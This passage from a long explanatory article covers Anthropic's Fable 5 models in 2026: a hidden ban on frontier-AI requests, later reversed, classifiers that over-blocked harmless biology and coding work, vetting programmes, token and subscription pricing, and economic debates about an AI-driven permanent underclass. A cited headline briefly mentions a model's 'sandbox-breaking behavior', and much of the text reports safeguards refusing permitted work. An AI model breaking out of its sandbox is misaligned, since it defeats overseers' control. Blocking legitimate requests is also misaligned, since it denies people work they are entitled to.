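Anthropic defended the limit with its usual argument for restricting rivals, that they might not have adequate safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also argued that building its existing ban on developing competing models into Fable 5 would avoid helping whoever was most willing to break the ban. This is a reason to have a limit but a much weaker reason to hide one, although a rival who doesn't know about a limit is presumably less likely to look for a way round it.

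The policy lasted about a day. On 10 June a spokesperson told Goldman that "we made the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the new classifiers. Requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like other blocked requests. The next day Anthropic revised the system card to match and noted the change in a list of corrections at the front.

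Lambert credited Anthropic with moving quickly but thought it had not fully restored trust. Zvi Mowshowitz was more forgiving. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, he called the silent version a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for not wanting others to develop frontier models with Fable, even if some of them were competitive.

The reversal ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, so the imbalance between AI companies that Jeremy Howard had complained about remained. For the debate about inequality, the secrecy was arguably the more serious problem. Without a fallback notice, users don't know they have received a worse answer, so they can't rewrite the question, try a competitor or complain. However, people found out only because Anthropic itself had published the policy, though deep in the document.

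### Changes from July to November

At first the blocks got broader. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional cybersecurity classifier aimed at hackers, which Anthropic had trained to end its dispute with the US government. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Programming was the main thing many customers were paying for, and programmers soon complained that the model had become stupider. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer who blogs as paddo (2026), the testing outfit BridgeBench took about a day to find that the model was the same but a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

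On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or biology homework would see far fewer blocks, and doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical questions. The remaining fallbacks, which still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

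After this update, total fallbacks reportedly fell by 67% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, but by only 7% on its developer platform. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% in both places and nothing else changed, biology had accounted for about 79% of all fallbacks on Claude.ai (0.67 ÷ 0.85) and about 8% on the developer platform (0.07 ÷ 0.85). These shares are approximate because the 85% is an average over Anthropic's products, but the difference between them is so large that exact figures probably wouldn't erase it. People who chat with Claude were mostly being blocked over health and science, and developers over something else, presumably mostly cybersecurity.

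So the August update did very little for developers, who had just become subject to July's classifier. Fable 5.1 brought them some relief on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises Claude Code users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the drop came from a rule change rather than a more accurate classifier, since Anthropic now let the public model look for vulnerabilities in source code. The system card adds that the classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, because Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

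By then Anthropic had begun to lose business because of the blocks. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Fable 5.1 also came with an unusually direct measurement of how much the classifiers lowered performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks for agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened. As paddo points out, the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster, and none is about cybersecurity, so the whole gap consisted of false positives.

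paddo treats the gap as solid because the standard error is about two points per model. That is a bit too confident. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is nearly three points if the errors are independent, which makes 5.1 points suggestive and no more. The better reason to believe in the gap is that both names refer to the same model and Anthropic itself blamed the safeguards. Since it also described those safeguards as earlier ones, customers who used Fable 5.1 after the release may have lost less than five points.

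Anthropic narrowed the blocks again in November with Fable 5.2. In early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and the office agent Cowork, the model produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

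A 60% cut in cybersecurity blocks and a 40% cut in biology blocks average out to 55% only if about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, assuming the two categories made up nearly all of them. Before August, by contrast, 79% of blocks on Claude.ai were for biology. The difference makes sense if the August update had already stopped most blocks of health questions and the newer figure includes a lot of programming in Claude Code.

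Combining the successive reductions gives only a rough estimate of the total change, because Anthropic measured them on different products and with different models. Biology blocks fell to 15% of their launch level in August and then by another 40%, to about 9% of the launch level. Cybersecurity blocks fell by 60% twice, to about 16% of their level on Fable 5 just before September, when July's stricter classifier was in force.

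All of these reductions are Anthropic's own figures, and Anthropic has been inconsistent about what the largest one measures. In August it described the 85% as a fall in biology-related fallbacks generally. In September it described it as a fall for harmless requests about "elementary biology and medical questions", a narrower category that excludes professional research. The outside tests from June can't be used to check these figures because they measured the launch classifiers. A later result is consistent with Anthropic's account, though it also comes from Anthropic. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, so the classifiers now seem to lower Fable's score very little on that test.

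### What still requires vetting

The changes have mostly helped people whose questions were never dangerous. Patients, students and ordinary programmers now have something close to the full model, but molecular biologists and penetration testers (people paid to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses) still don't. Fable 5.2 redirects penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus 4.8, and most biology research to Opus 5. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's list of redirected work also included searching for vulnerabilities in binaries, which are finished programs whose source code isn't available.

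Teams can apply to one of two programmes to have these blocks lifted, using a form on Anthropic's website. The Cyber Verification Program is for defensive security work. When Fable 5.1 came out, the programme offered only Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic promised to add Mythos soon. Security teams can now apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and some other models.

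The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology, letting accepted scientists use Mythos for professional research and development. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

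Members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme may still have trouble using Fable. paddo quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who claimed to be in the programme and still found Fable unusable for detection engineering, which means writing the rules that detect an attack in progress. Another commenter reported that Anthropic lifts safeguards for organisations but not for individual users. Both remarks are anonymous and date from September, before the programme included Mythos, and the first may be out of date.

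Any customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can have Mythos, the less restricted model, check its code without being vetted through the Cyber Verification Program. It does this through Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos, scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. The customer gets what Mythos finds but can't give it other instructions. This qualifies the point that money couldn't buy a way past the classifiers. A freelance security researcher on a personal plan still has to apply to the program or use Fable and Opus.

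## What access cost and how the terms changed

For people whose questions the classifiers don't flag, the main limit on using Fable is its price. Anthropic published the price per token on the first day and has lowered it since. The subscription terms were harder to follow, because Anthropic kept moving the date when subscribers would have to pay extra and then applied the change only to its cheaper plans.

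### Token prices

At launch, a million tokens on Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Opus 4.8 cost half as much, at $5 and $25, according to Apidog's *Claude Opus 4.8 Pricing*. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125, and Quartz (2026) called Fable 5's lower price a significant reduction. The roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing could now get Anthropic's best model for 60% less. Everyone else had only been able to buy Opus, so the best model available to them now cost twice as much.

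Even so, Anthropic had charged the public more for earlier models. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75, 50% more than Fable 5.

When the model works as an agent, input and output are only part of the bill. An agent does a job in many small steps, and at each step its software sends the model everything from the job so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. Anthropic can store text the model has already processed and charge less when the next request reuses it. The reused tokens, called *cached* tokens, cost a tenth of the normal input price on most Claude models, which came to $1 per million on Fable 5 and 50 cents on Opus 4.8.

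Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find and repair a fault in a large program. The agent reads 200,000 tokens of new material, takes 80 steps, rereads an average of 100,000 stored tokens at each step, and writes 100,000 tokens. On Fable 5 the cost is:

- **Fresh input:** 0.2 million tokens × $10 = $2
- **Cached input:** 8 million tokens × $1 = $8
- **Output:** 0.1 million tokens × $50 = $5

With caching, the job would cost $15 instead of $87. The $15 excludes the initial charge for storing text in the cache, which is 1.25 times the input price for a copy that lasts five minutes and would probably add a dollar or two.

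The table gives prices per million tokens and, in the last column, the cost of this one job.

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | The example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (on sale in June) | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $7.50 |
| Fable 5 (June) | $10 | $1 | $50 | $15.00 |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $9.00 |
| Opus 5.5 (on sale by October) | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $4.40 |
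| Fable 5.2 (November) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $7.20 |

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of cached tokens by 75% and left the other two prices alone. The example job became 40% cheaper because rereading cached tokens had made up more than half of its cost. Notebookcheck's *Claude Fable 5.1 is not included in your Pro subscription* reports that Anthropic estimated savings of about 25% for typical workloads and up to 45% for agent-heavy ones. Someone who sent one long document and asked one question about it saved nothing until November, when Anthropic lowered the basic prices to $8 and $40.

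By then the example job cost 30 cents less on Anthropic's best public model than it had on Opus 4.8 in June. A programmer who couldn't justify paying for Fable 5 at launch could use a better model five months later for no more than Opus 4.8 had cost. But that saving depends on the job's heavy use of caching. The document question from the start of this account, which cost $1.50 on Fable 5, costs $1.20 on Fable 5.2 and would have cost 75 cents on Opus 4.8.

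The second-best model also got cheaper. Opus 5.5 costs half as much as Fable 5.2 for fresh input and output, just as Opus 4.8 cost half as much as Fable 5. The best model has therefore become more affordable, which matters to freelancers worried about the bill. But its price relative to the next model down has hardly changed, which matters more to those worried about better-equipped competitors.

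### What a finished job costs

Two models often use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so comparing their prices per token can be misleading. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more economical than its earlier models, and reported that it had the highest score of any frontier model on FrontierCode, a coding test run by Cognition, even at medium effort. The effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers. If Fable 5 could do a job in half as many tokens as Opus 4.8, the job would cost the same on both.

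The cost of using Fable 5.2 depends heavily on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis measured the cost per task on its Intelligence Index, and CloudZero (2026), a company that sells software for tracking such bills, collected the results. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, about twice as much as Fable 5.1 at $12.99, even though Fable 5.2 has a lower price per token. At high effort, the default for developers, it cost $9.08 and its score fell only from 65 to 62. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored 59 and cost $10.04.

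So on this set of tasks, a buyer who chose the "cheaper" Opus at full effort paid more for a worse result. The best result required three more points, which cost an extra $17.46 per task. Benchmark tasks aren't office work, and CloudZero has an interest in customers finding their AI bills confusing. But the figures suggest that price may separate people who can afford to run Fable at full effort from people who can't more sharply than it separates Fable from Opus.

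Subscribers may not notice which side of that division they are on. Notebookcheck found that Fable 5.1 defaulted to high effort in Claude Code but to medium effort on the Claude website and in Cowork. Users could change the setting if they knew about it.

Developers could also get Fable 5 at half price by sending work in batches, which CloudZero says are returned within 24 hours. That brought the price down to $5 and $25, the same as Opus 4.8 at its ordinary rate. Batches suit someone with a thousand contracts to summarise overnight, but they are of little use for an agent that needs the result of one step before taking the next.

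Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts case by case, so a large company may pay less per token than a freelancer. It says discounts for academic research may be available but gives no terms.

Gizmodo complained that a harmless prompt used up tokens even when a classifier rejected it. Anthropic promises in its price list not to charge for a failed web search but gives no rule for a blocked request, so the complaint is hard to settle from the list. If Anthropic does charge for blocked requests, a 200-token question on Fable 5 costs only a fifth of a cent. A block late in a long job could cost more, because sending a request with 100,000 tokens of earlier work costs 10 cents if that text is cached and $1 if it isn't.

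### How far a subscription went

Before Fable 5 went offline, subscribers paid much less for it than developers who were billed by the token. According to *What will a Claude Fable 5 agent run cost?* (2026), an online cost calculator, Simon Willison used $110.42 worth of tokens on launch day, $99.26 of it in a single session, on a plan that cost $100 a month. At token prices, 20 days of such use in a month would have cost about $2,200, which helps explain why heavy users dreaded the switch to usage credits.

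The Reddit user whose meter rose by 2% a minute, enough to use up a $200 plan's allowance in 50 minutes, had the opposite complaint. Anthropic's plans have commonly had one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. If the meter tracked the five-hour limit, the user faced a wait of around four hours after 50 minutes of work, but if it tracked the weekly limit, the plan was nearly useless for that kind of work.

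Neither of these is a typical session. Usage meters count tokens, not minutes, and some people use far more tokens per minute than others. A 2,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 7 cents at Fable 5's prices, so the $15 job above costs about as much as 200 such questions. An agent can also start several helpers that all use tokens at once. Someone asking about a contract or a recipe would need days to use as many tokens as a programmer's agents use in a morning.

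The Reddit user's comparison with Opus 4.8 is more informative than the 50-minute figure. Anthropic confirms that Fable models use up a plan's limits faster than its other models. A subscriber who switched to Fable 5 and worked as before should have expected to run out sooner, perhaps about twice as fast if the limits follow token prices.

### The forecast for 23 June

The X user who dated the start of the underclass to 23 June took the date from Anthropic's schedule for usage credits. The schedule lapsed because Fable 5 was still offline that day.

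Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and paid plans would include it through 7 July, with subscribers able to spend up to half of their weekly limit on it. Anthropic had offered two weeks at launch, so this was a week shorter, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) pointed out. Subscribers complained, and a few hours before the model was due to leave their plans, Anthropic extended the deadline to 12 July, according to Android Authority (2026). Noqta reported a second extension, to 19 July, and said that Anthropic still intended to bring Fable 5 back to subscriptions permanently once it had enough computing capacity.

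It did so the next day, but only for some subscribers:

| Period | Pro plans and standard Team seats | Max plans and premium Team seats |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Included | Included |
| 12–30 June | Offline | Offline |
| 1–19 July | Included, up to half of the weekly limit | Included, up to half of the weekly limit |
| From 20 July | Usage credits, with a one-time $100 credit | Included, up to half of the weekly limit |
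| From 1 September (Fable 5.1) | Usage credits, with no new one-time credit | Included, up to half of the weekly limit |
| From 9 November (Fable 5.2) | Usage credits, after a temporary launch offer | Included, up to half of the weekly limit |

Companies buy Team plans by the seat, and premium seats cost more and allow more use than standard ones. Before the extra charge began, Pro subscribers had Fable 5 included in their plan for parts of 23 days, rather than the 14 Anthropic originally planned. For most of that time, they could use only half of their allowance on it.

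The first employees to lose included use apparently worked at large companies. The July offer covered premium seats on Anthropic's older Enterprise plans but not standard seats, which also didn't qualify for the $100 credit.

The credit softened the change for a while. At Fable 5's prices, $100 paid for six of the $15 jobs or about 1,400 of the short questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* required subscribers to claim the money by 2 August, spend it by 17 September, and have a payment method on their account. It gave companies on a Team plan $100 per standard seat, up to $2,500 in total, so a company with 100 such seats got $25 per seat.

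Max subscribers did better, but their limits still fell. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that Anthropic cut regular limits by 33% on the same day. This was the end of a bonus that, according to Noqta, had raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50% through 19 July. If the usual limit is 100, going from 150 back to 100 is a cut of a third. If a subscriber could spend half of the raised limit on Fable 5, the Fable allowance fell from 75 to 50 on the same scale.

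### Capacity or competition

Anthropic attributed all of this to demand. It told customers that interest in Fable 5 was much higher than expected and that it expanded access as more computing capacity became available, according to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026).

Willison attributed the change of plan to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, less confidently, in part to Kimi 3, a Chinese model. He asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder also thought competition was the likely reason, and described GPT-5.6 Sol as similar in performance at a third of the cost.

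The two explanations are largely compatible. A shortage of computing capacity explains why Anthropic wanted to meter Fable 5, but not why the company had room for Max subscribers in mid-July. New hardware may have arrived then. The end of the bonus limits would also have freed some capacity on the same day that Fable 5 became a lasting part of the plans. But Anthropic had moved its deadline within hours when subscribers objected on 7 July, which suggests that it was acting more from fear of losing customers than on a schedule of hardware deliveries. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to train new models less to serve its subscribers. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered without Anthropic's internal figures.

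Competition is a more encouraging explanation than capacity for people who fear an underclass, because it would mean that Anthropic improved its offer because subscribers could leave. If capacity alone had set the terms, subscribers could only have waited. But Anthropic improved the offer most for those paying $100 or more, while subscribers on the $20 plan got only two short extensions and a credit that has since expired.

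### The division that remained

On 20 July, Anthropic introduced different access terms for cheaper and more expensive plans, and it has kept that division through two new versions of the model. A general paywall, with every subscriber paying for each use of Fable, never took effect.

Pro costs $20 a month in the United States. Max costs $100 and includes five times as much use, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. The $200 plan, which Anthropic now sells under the name Ultra, includes ten times Pro's weekly use, so the three plans offer about the same weekly use per dollar. But a Max subscriber can spend the equivalent of two and a half Pro allowances on Fable each week, while a Pro subscriber can't spend any of the allowance on it.

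Limited capacity could still be why Anthropic left Fable out of Pro. Notebookcheck calls Pro the most popular tier, so even a little Fable use per subscriber would add up. But leaving it out also gives people a reason to upgrade. Anthropic has added another reason by giving subscribers monthly credits for its developer platform worth $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra, the full price of each plan, while Pro subscribers get none.

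Upgrading from Pro to Max costs an extra $80 a month. In July, $80 in usage credits bought five of the example jobs on Fable 5, and since November it has bought eleven on Fable 5.2. Someone who needs the best model only for an occasional hard problem is better off staying on Pro and paying for each job. The plan's terms mainly hurt people who want to use Fable every day but can't afford the extra $80 a month.

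Free users get neither Fable nor Opus and can't buy usage credits, so they would have to start with a paid plan or a developer account.

When Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic temporarily let users with Pro plans and standard Team seats spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable models. CloudZero found no end date in the announcement and advised customers not to budget around the offer. If Anthropic repeats this with every release, subscribers on the cheaper plans will get to try each new model and then have to pay by use.

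Many people use a plan their employer chose. A standard Team seat costs $25 a month and a premium one $125, so an employer can give Fable to some employees and not others. Team owners also control which models their staff can select. On Enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 is off until an administrator turns it on, though in some cases it turns on automatically after seven days. Berjikly predicted in launch week that finance departments would have a large say in who got the best model, which was a good prediction.

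The difference between $20 and $100 is also a larger share of income in poorer countries. Anthropic bills developers in US dollars, at the same list price per token in Manila as in Chicago. Anthropic says the price of Pro varies somewhat by region, but there are no standing discounts on individual plans. At US prices, Pro costs 0.4% of a $5,000 monthly income and 5% of a $400 one. Max costs 2% of the higher income and 25% of the lower.

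Paying by the job doesn't remove the difference. If both people work 160 hours a month, the first earns about $31 an hour and the second earns $2.50. The example job costs each of them $7.20 on Fable 5.2. To cover that cost, the model has to save the first person 14 minutes of work and the second nearly three hours. A programmer on the lower wage who charges clients abroad foreign rates may still profit well from using it. One who works for local clients at local rates has much less reason to buy the best model, even though Anthropic's terms don't prevent it.

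## What would make an underclass permanent

By November, Fable cost less than at launch and its classifiers blocked far fewer harmless questions. The fear of a permanent underclass is a prediction about decades, so these improvements don't rule it out. People who use the phrase usually have in mind one of two obstacles to catching up: rivals always have better AI, or AI does the work itself and leaves people without savings no way to earn any.

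### From Myrdal to Silicon Valley

The economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into debates about American poverty in the early 1960s. He meant people who were unemployed, underemployed or unemployable and were drifting ever further from the rest of the country. Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026) links the word's spread in that decade to factory workers whom automation had left behind. Many journalists and some academics later used it to describe poor people's behaviour, such as crime and drug use. The sociologist William Julius Wilson stuck to economic causes, and argued in 1978 that changes in the economy and technology had made the black underclass in American cities permanent. He later switched to "ghetto poor", after the sociologist Herbert Gans criticised "underclass" as a racial code word.

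The phrase "permanent underclass" caught on in Silicon Valley in 2025 with a new meaning. In a New Yorker column, Kyle Chayka treated it as an online joke with a sincere fear behind it. As Sun explains the theory, people have limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour, and after that everyone stays in the class they are in. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, told Sun that this year was a person's "last chance to be a part of the innovation."

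Myrdal was describing people who had already lost their place in the economy, while the new phrase circulates mostly among people doing well in it. Sun reports that most economists and AI experts do not expect this scenario. But some people who know the technology well take a version of it seriously, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warned in January 2026 that AI might create an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass", starting with people of lower intellectual ability and growing as the models improve.

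### Competition and replacement

Suppose two translators compete for the same clients, and only one can afford the best model. If that translator works faster and wins more contracts, a cheaper subscription would solve the other's problem. This competition mechanism is behind most complaints about Fable 5, including the forecast that Gizmodo reported.

Suppose the clients start sending their documents straight to an AI system. Neither translator gets any work, and giving them both Fable for free wouldn't help. They would need to own assets, such as shares in the companies that profit from the AI, or receive a share of those profits through the government. This is the replacement mechanism, which most of the economic writing is about.

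Anthropic's prices and vetting rules can directly affect who wins when people compete using AI. They have very little to do with whether AI replaces workers, which could happen even if everyone got the same model on the same day. Complaints about usage credits are therefore weak evidence that an underclass would be permanent, and cutting prices would do little to address that fear.

### How capital could replace labour

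The argument about replacement starts from how income is divided. Historically, workers have received about 60% as wages, and most of the rest has gone to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and the companies that hold them. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty's account, though wrong about the past, will probably hold in the future.

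Piketty was wrong about the past, on this view, because capital has needed workers. A workshop with more hammers than hands gains little from another hammer and a lot from another worker. So when the rich pile up capital, its returns fall and wages rise, which limits the inequality that saving alone can cause. If robots can pick up the hammers, that correction stops. For inequality then to grow indefinitely, four things have to hold:

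1. Machines can do essentially all the work that people pay for, or offer a close enough substitute, and there are plenty of machines.
2. The rich continue to save more than others or to earn higher returns.
3. Nothing resets their fortunes, such as a war or an heir who spends everything.
4. Governments don't redistribute much of the wealth.

The first condition alone would produce very high inequality because people already own very unequal amounts of capital. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. Many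 of the rest have their savings in a house, which robots can't use to produce much.

The second condition makes a large gap grow. If a person with $1 million and another with $10,000 both earn 8% a year and reinvest everything, the first is still 100 times as rich after 50 years. If the richer one earns 10% while the other still earns 8%, the ratio grows to about 250. A person who starts with nothing and can't earn a wage stays at nothing, whatever the rate of return.

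The rich may well keep earning more, because small savers can't buy into many of the fastest-growing companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. But AI could reverse this trend by making it cheaper to pool small savings or to value a private company.

The same logic applies between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely by importing machines and techniques that made their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, poor countries can't catch up this way, and that would hurt the researcher in Lagos who can't afford a powerful computer today more than the price of tokens does.

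### What happens to wages on the way

Trammell and Patel mostly describe an end state. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages might change on the way there. They divide all work into small tasks, rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit on what machines can do rises steadily.

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation first raises wages. As machines take over the easy tasks, output grows and the tasks that still need people become more valuable, because everything else depends on them. But each newly automated task also pushes workers into the tasks that remain. Past a certain point, labour is no longer scarce in those tasks, and the wage falls to what a machine doing the same work would earn. This can happen before machines can do everything. Investment can counteract the fall, because adding machines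 to the automated tasks makes the remaining human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" simulates four versions of the race between automation and investment. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages rise indefinitely at about the pace of the past century. If machines can do all human work within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times faster and wages collapse. In the fourth version, AI quickly automates a large block of work, perhaps most office jobs, but many harder tasks remain for people. Wages collapse, then start rising again once investment catches up.

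In that fourth case, the collapse in wages might not be permanent, but people living through it would see the same falling wages as in the cases with full automation, and might reasonably conclude that the underclass had arrived. Whether wages recovered would depend on how much work machines still couldn't do, which nobody knows in advance. A recovery could also come too late for people who had already spent their savings.

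Averages could also hide an underclass. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while automation devalues most other people's work. But society might reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, even when machines could do them. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages can keep growing.

### Why the losers might not recover their power

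Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a more political argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They assume that AI can do nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people. Money would then buy results much more easily than it does now. Today an investor has to find a talented founder and persuade them to take the job, but anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of an AI researcher. Venture capital funds might start hundreds of AI-run companies without hiring a founder. People without money would then lose their usual way of becoming powerful.

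Drago and Laine conclude that people who hold significant capital when this happens will have a "permanent advantage". They compare this to what economists call the resource curse, in which countries that live off oil neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Drago expects AI to have the same effect on governments that no longer need their people's work. The essays also cite Walter Scheidel's history *The Great Leveler*, which attributes past large falls in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and only rarely to voters' choices.

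The comparison with oil is useful, but it supplies a counterexample in Norway, where oil money pays for a high standard of living for everyone. Drago and Laine use Norway as their best case. It was already a democracy when it found oil. If that is why it escaped the resource curse, a country's institutions when AI starts replacing workers may matter more than how much capital its citizens hold. Drago and Laine would reply that oil never replaced Norway's workers, so its politicians still needed them.

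They also mention competition between better and worse AI. In politics, they write, candidates with more money would have an edge if expensive AI were meaningfully better than the AI small campaigns could afford. They expect this to matter less than AI's wider effect on how ideas spread.

### How poor the underclass would be

Scott Alexander argues that the worry is misguided in his Astral Codex Ten reply, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. The title is a joke about how rich everyone might be. Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so if AI executives own galaxies, Alexander writes, the worst case is owning a moon in one of them. He thinks the meme preys on "neurotic well-off people" who fear being merely comfortable while others become oligarchs.

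Alexander gave the argument more plainly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If AI doesn't make human labour obsolete, people can still earn a living. If it does, and the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could still live as well as now if about 1% of the new wealth reached them. In the United States, charity already redistributes about 2% of income and the government about 25%.

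The arithmetic is right, and it shows that an underclass in a hugely richer world wouldn't have to be poor in absolute terms. But the people with the least are the ones who depend on the 1%. The 25% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because modern governments raise much of their money by taxing wages, and this future would have few wages to tax. And a Nigerian has no claim on American welfare. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries AI disrupts could have a very bad time, possibly for longer than their savings last, but he wouldn't call that permanent.

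He also concedes that a permanent gap in wealth might remain and might bother some people. He and Trammell therefore disagree less than they seem to, since Trammell and Patel are writing about relative shares and later added a note that wages in their scenario "may even be very high". Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result with a formal model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker. If that computing costs $40 an hour, people can still earn $40 an hour, even if the rest of the economy has grown so much that all wages together are a negligible share of income.

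*On Owning Galaxies* questions whether today's property rights would survive such an upheaval, as both camps assume. If those rights didn't survive, buying shares now would be no protection, and today's rich couldn't count on staying rich either.

### Limits on the owners' share

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the owners' share of income but doubts that it would approach 100%. A lot depends on how readily firms swap workers for machines, which is called the "elasticity of substitution". If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. When it is above 1, the owners' share rises as capital accumulates. Most estimates from past data are well below 1, though Trammell and Patel expect AI to change that.

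Even an elasticity above 1 isn't enough for accumulation to push the owners' share toward 100%. Investing in another machine also has to remain worthwhile forever. Albrecht assumes savers want 3% to 5% a year for waiting, on top of whatever the machine loses in value. Traditional equipment loses perhaps 7% a year, so it has to earn about 11% for a saver who wants 4%. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% a year, which raises the figure to 34%. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing workers but also makes last year's machines obsolete. Accumulation might therefore stop with the owners' share at 60% or 70%.

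This is a good objection to the idea that capital would take everything, but a weaker one to the idea of an underclass. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, total wages would still be five times higher, but superstars might earn nearly all of them. Labour's share doesn't measure how many people can live on their wages or save anything.

Falling prices are another possible limit, which Trammell and Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discussed in a June 2026 interview with Patel. If the number of robot-made chairs rises 100-fold and the price of each falls 200-fold, total spending on chairs halves. The number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. If most automated goods follow the same pattern, spending may shift to services in which people want a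 human involved.

Imas calls this the "relational" sector. It includes performers, and could include doctors if patients will pay for a person to explain the diagnosis after AI has done the rest of the work. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for a one-off art print when they believed a person had made it. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, but the number of copies didn't affect the value of the AI print. That suggests people were paying for a connection with the artist, which may not matter as much to them in services like tax preparation.

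Trammell expects the opposite outcome, though not confidently. He suggests that a Mongolian economist in the distant past might have predicted that once machines supplied enough yurts and yogurt, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new things to buy. AI may likewise invent goods that nobody can yet imagine, and spending on them would go to the owners of machines. For now, demand for computing seems to fit his forecast. Patel pointed out that an H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. Imas's main complaint was that economists lack the data to choose between these forecasts, including basic figures on how demand responds to price.

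### Whether governments could share the gains

Trammell and Patel see a progressive global tax on capital as essentially the only way to keep wealth from concentrating. They also explain why it would be difficult. If capital earns 5% a year and investors put all their new money in a country with lower taxes, that country takes about a decade to build up twice as much capital as its rival. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes one year. A government that taxed robot factories heavily on its own could therefore lose them quickly.

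Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers while the economy still needs them. The tax would reduce investment, so each worker would have fewer machines to work with and earn less. The two positions are compatible if the tax comes after the economy stops needing workers, but a government might not know when that had happened.

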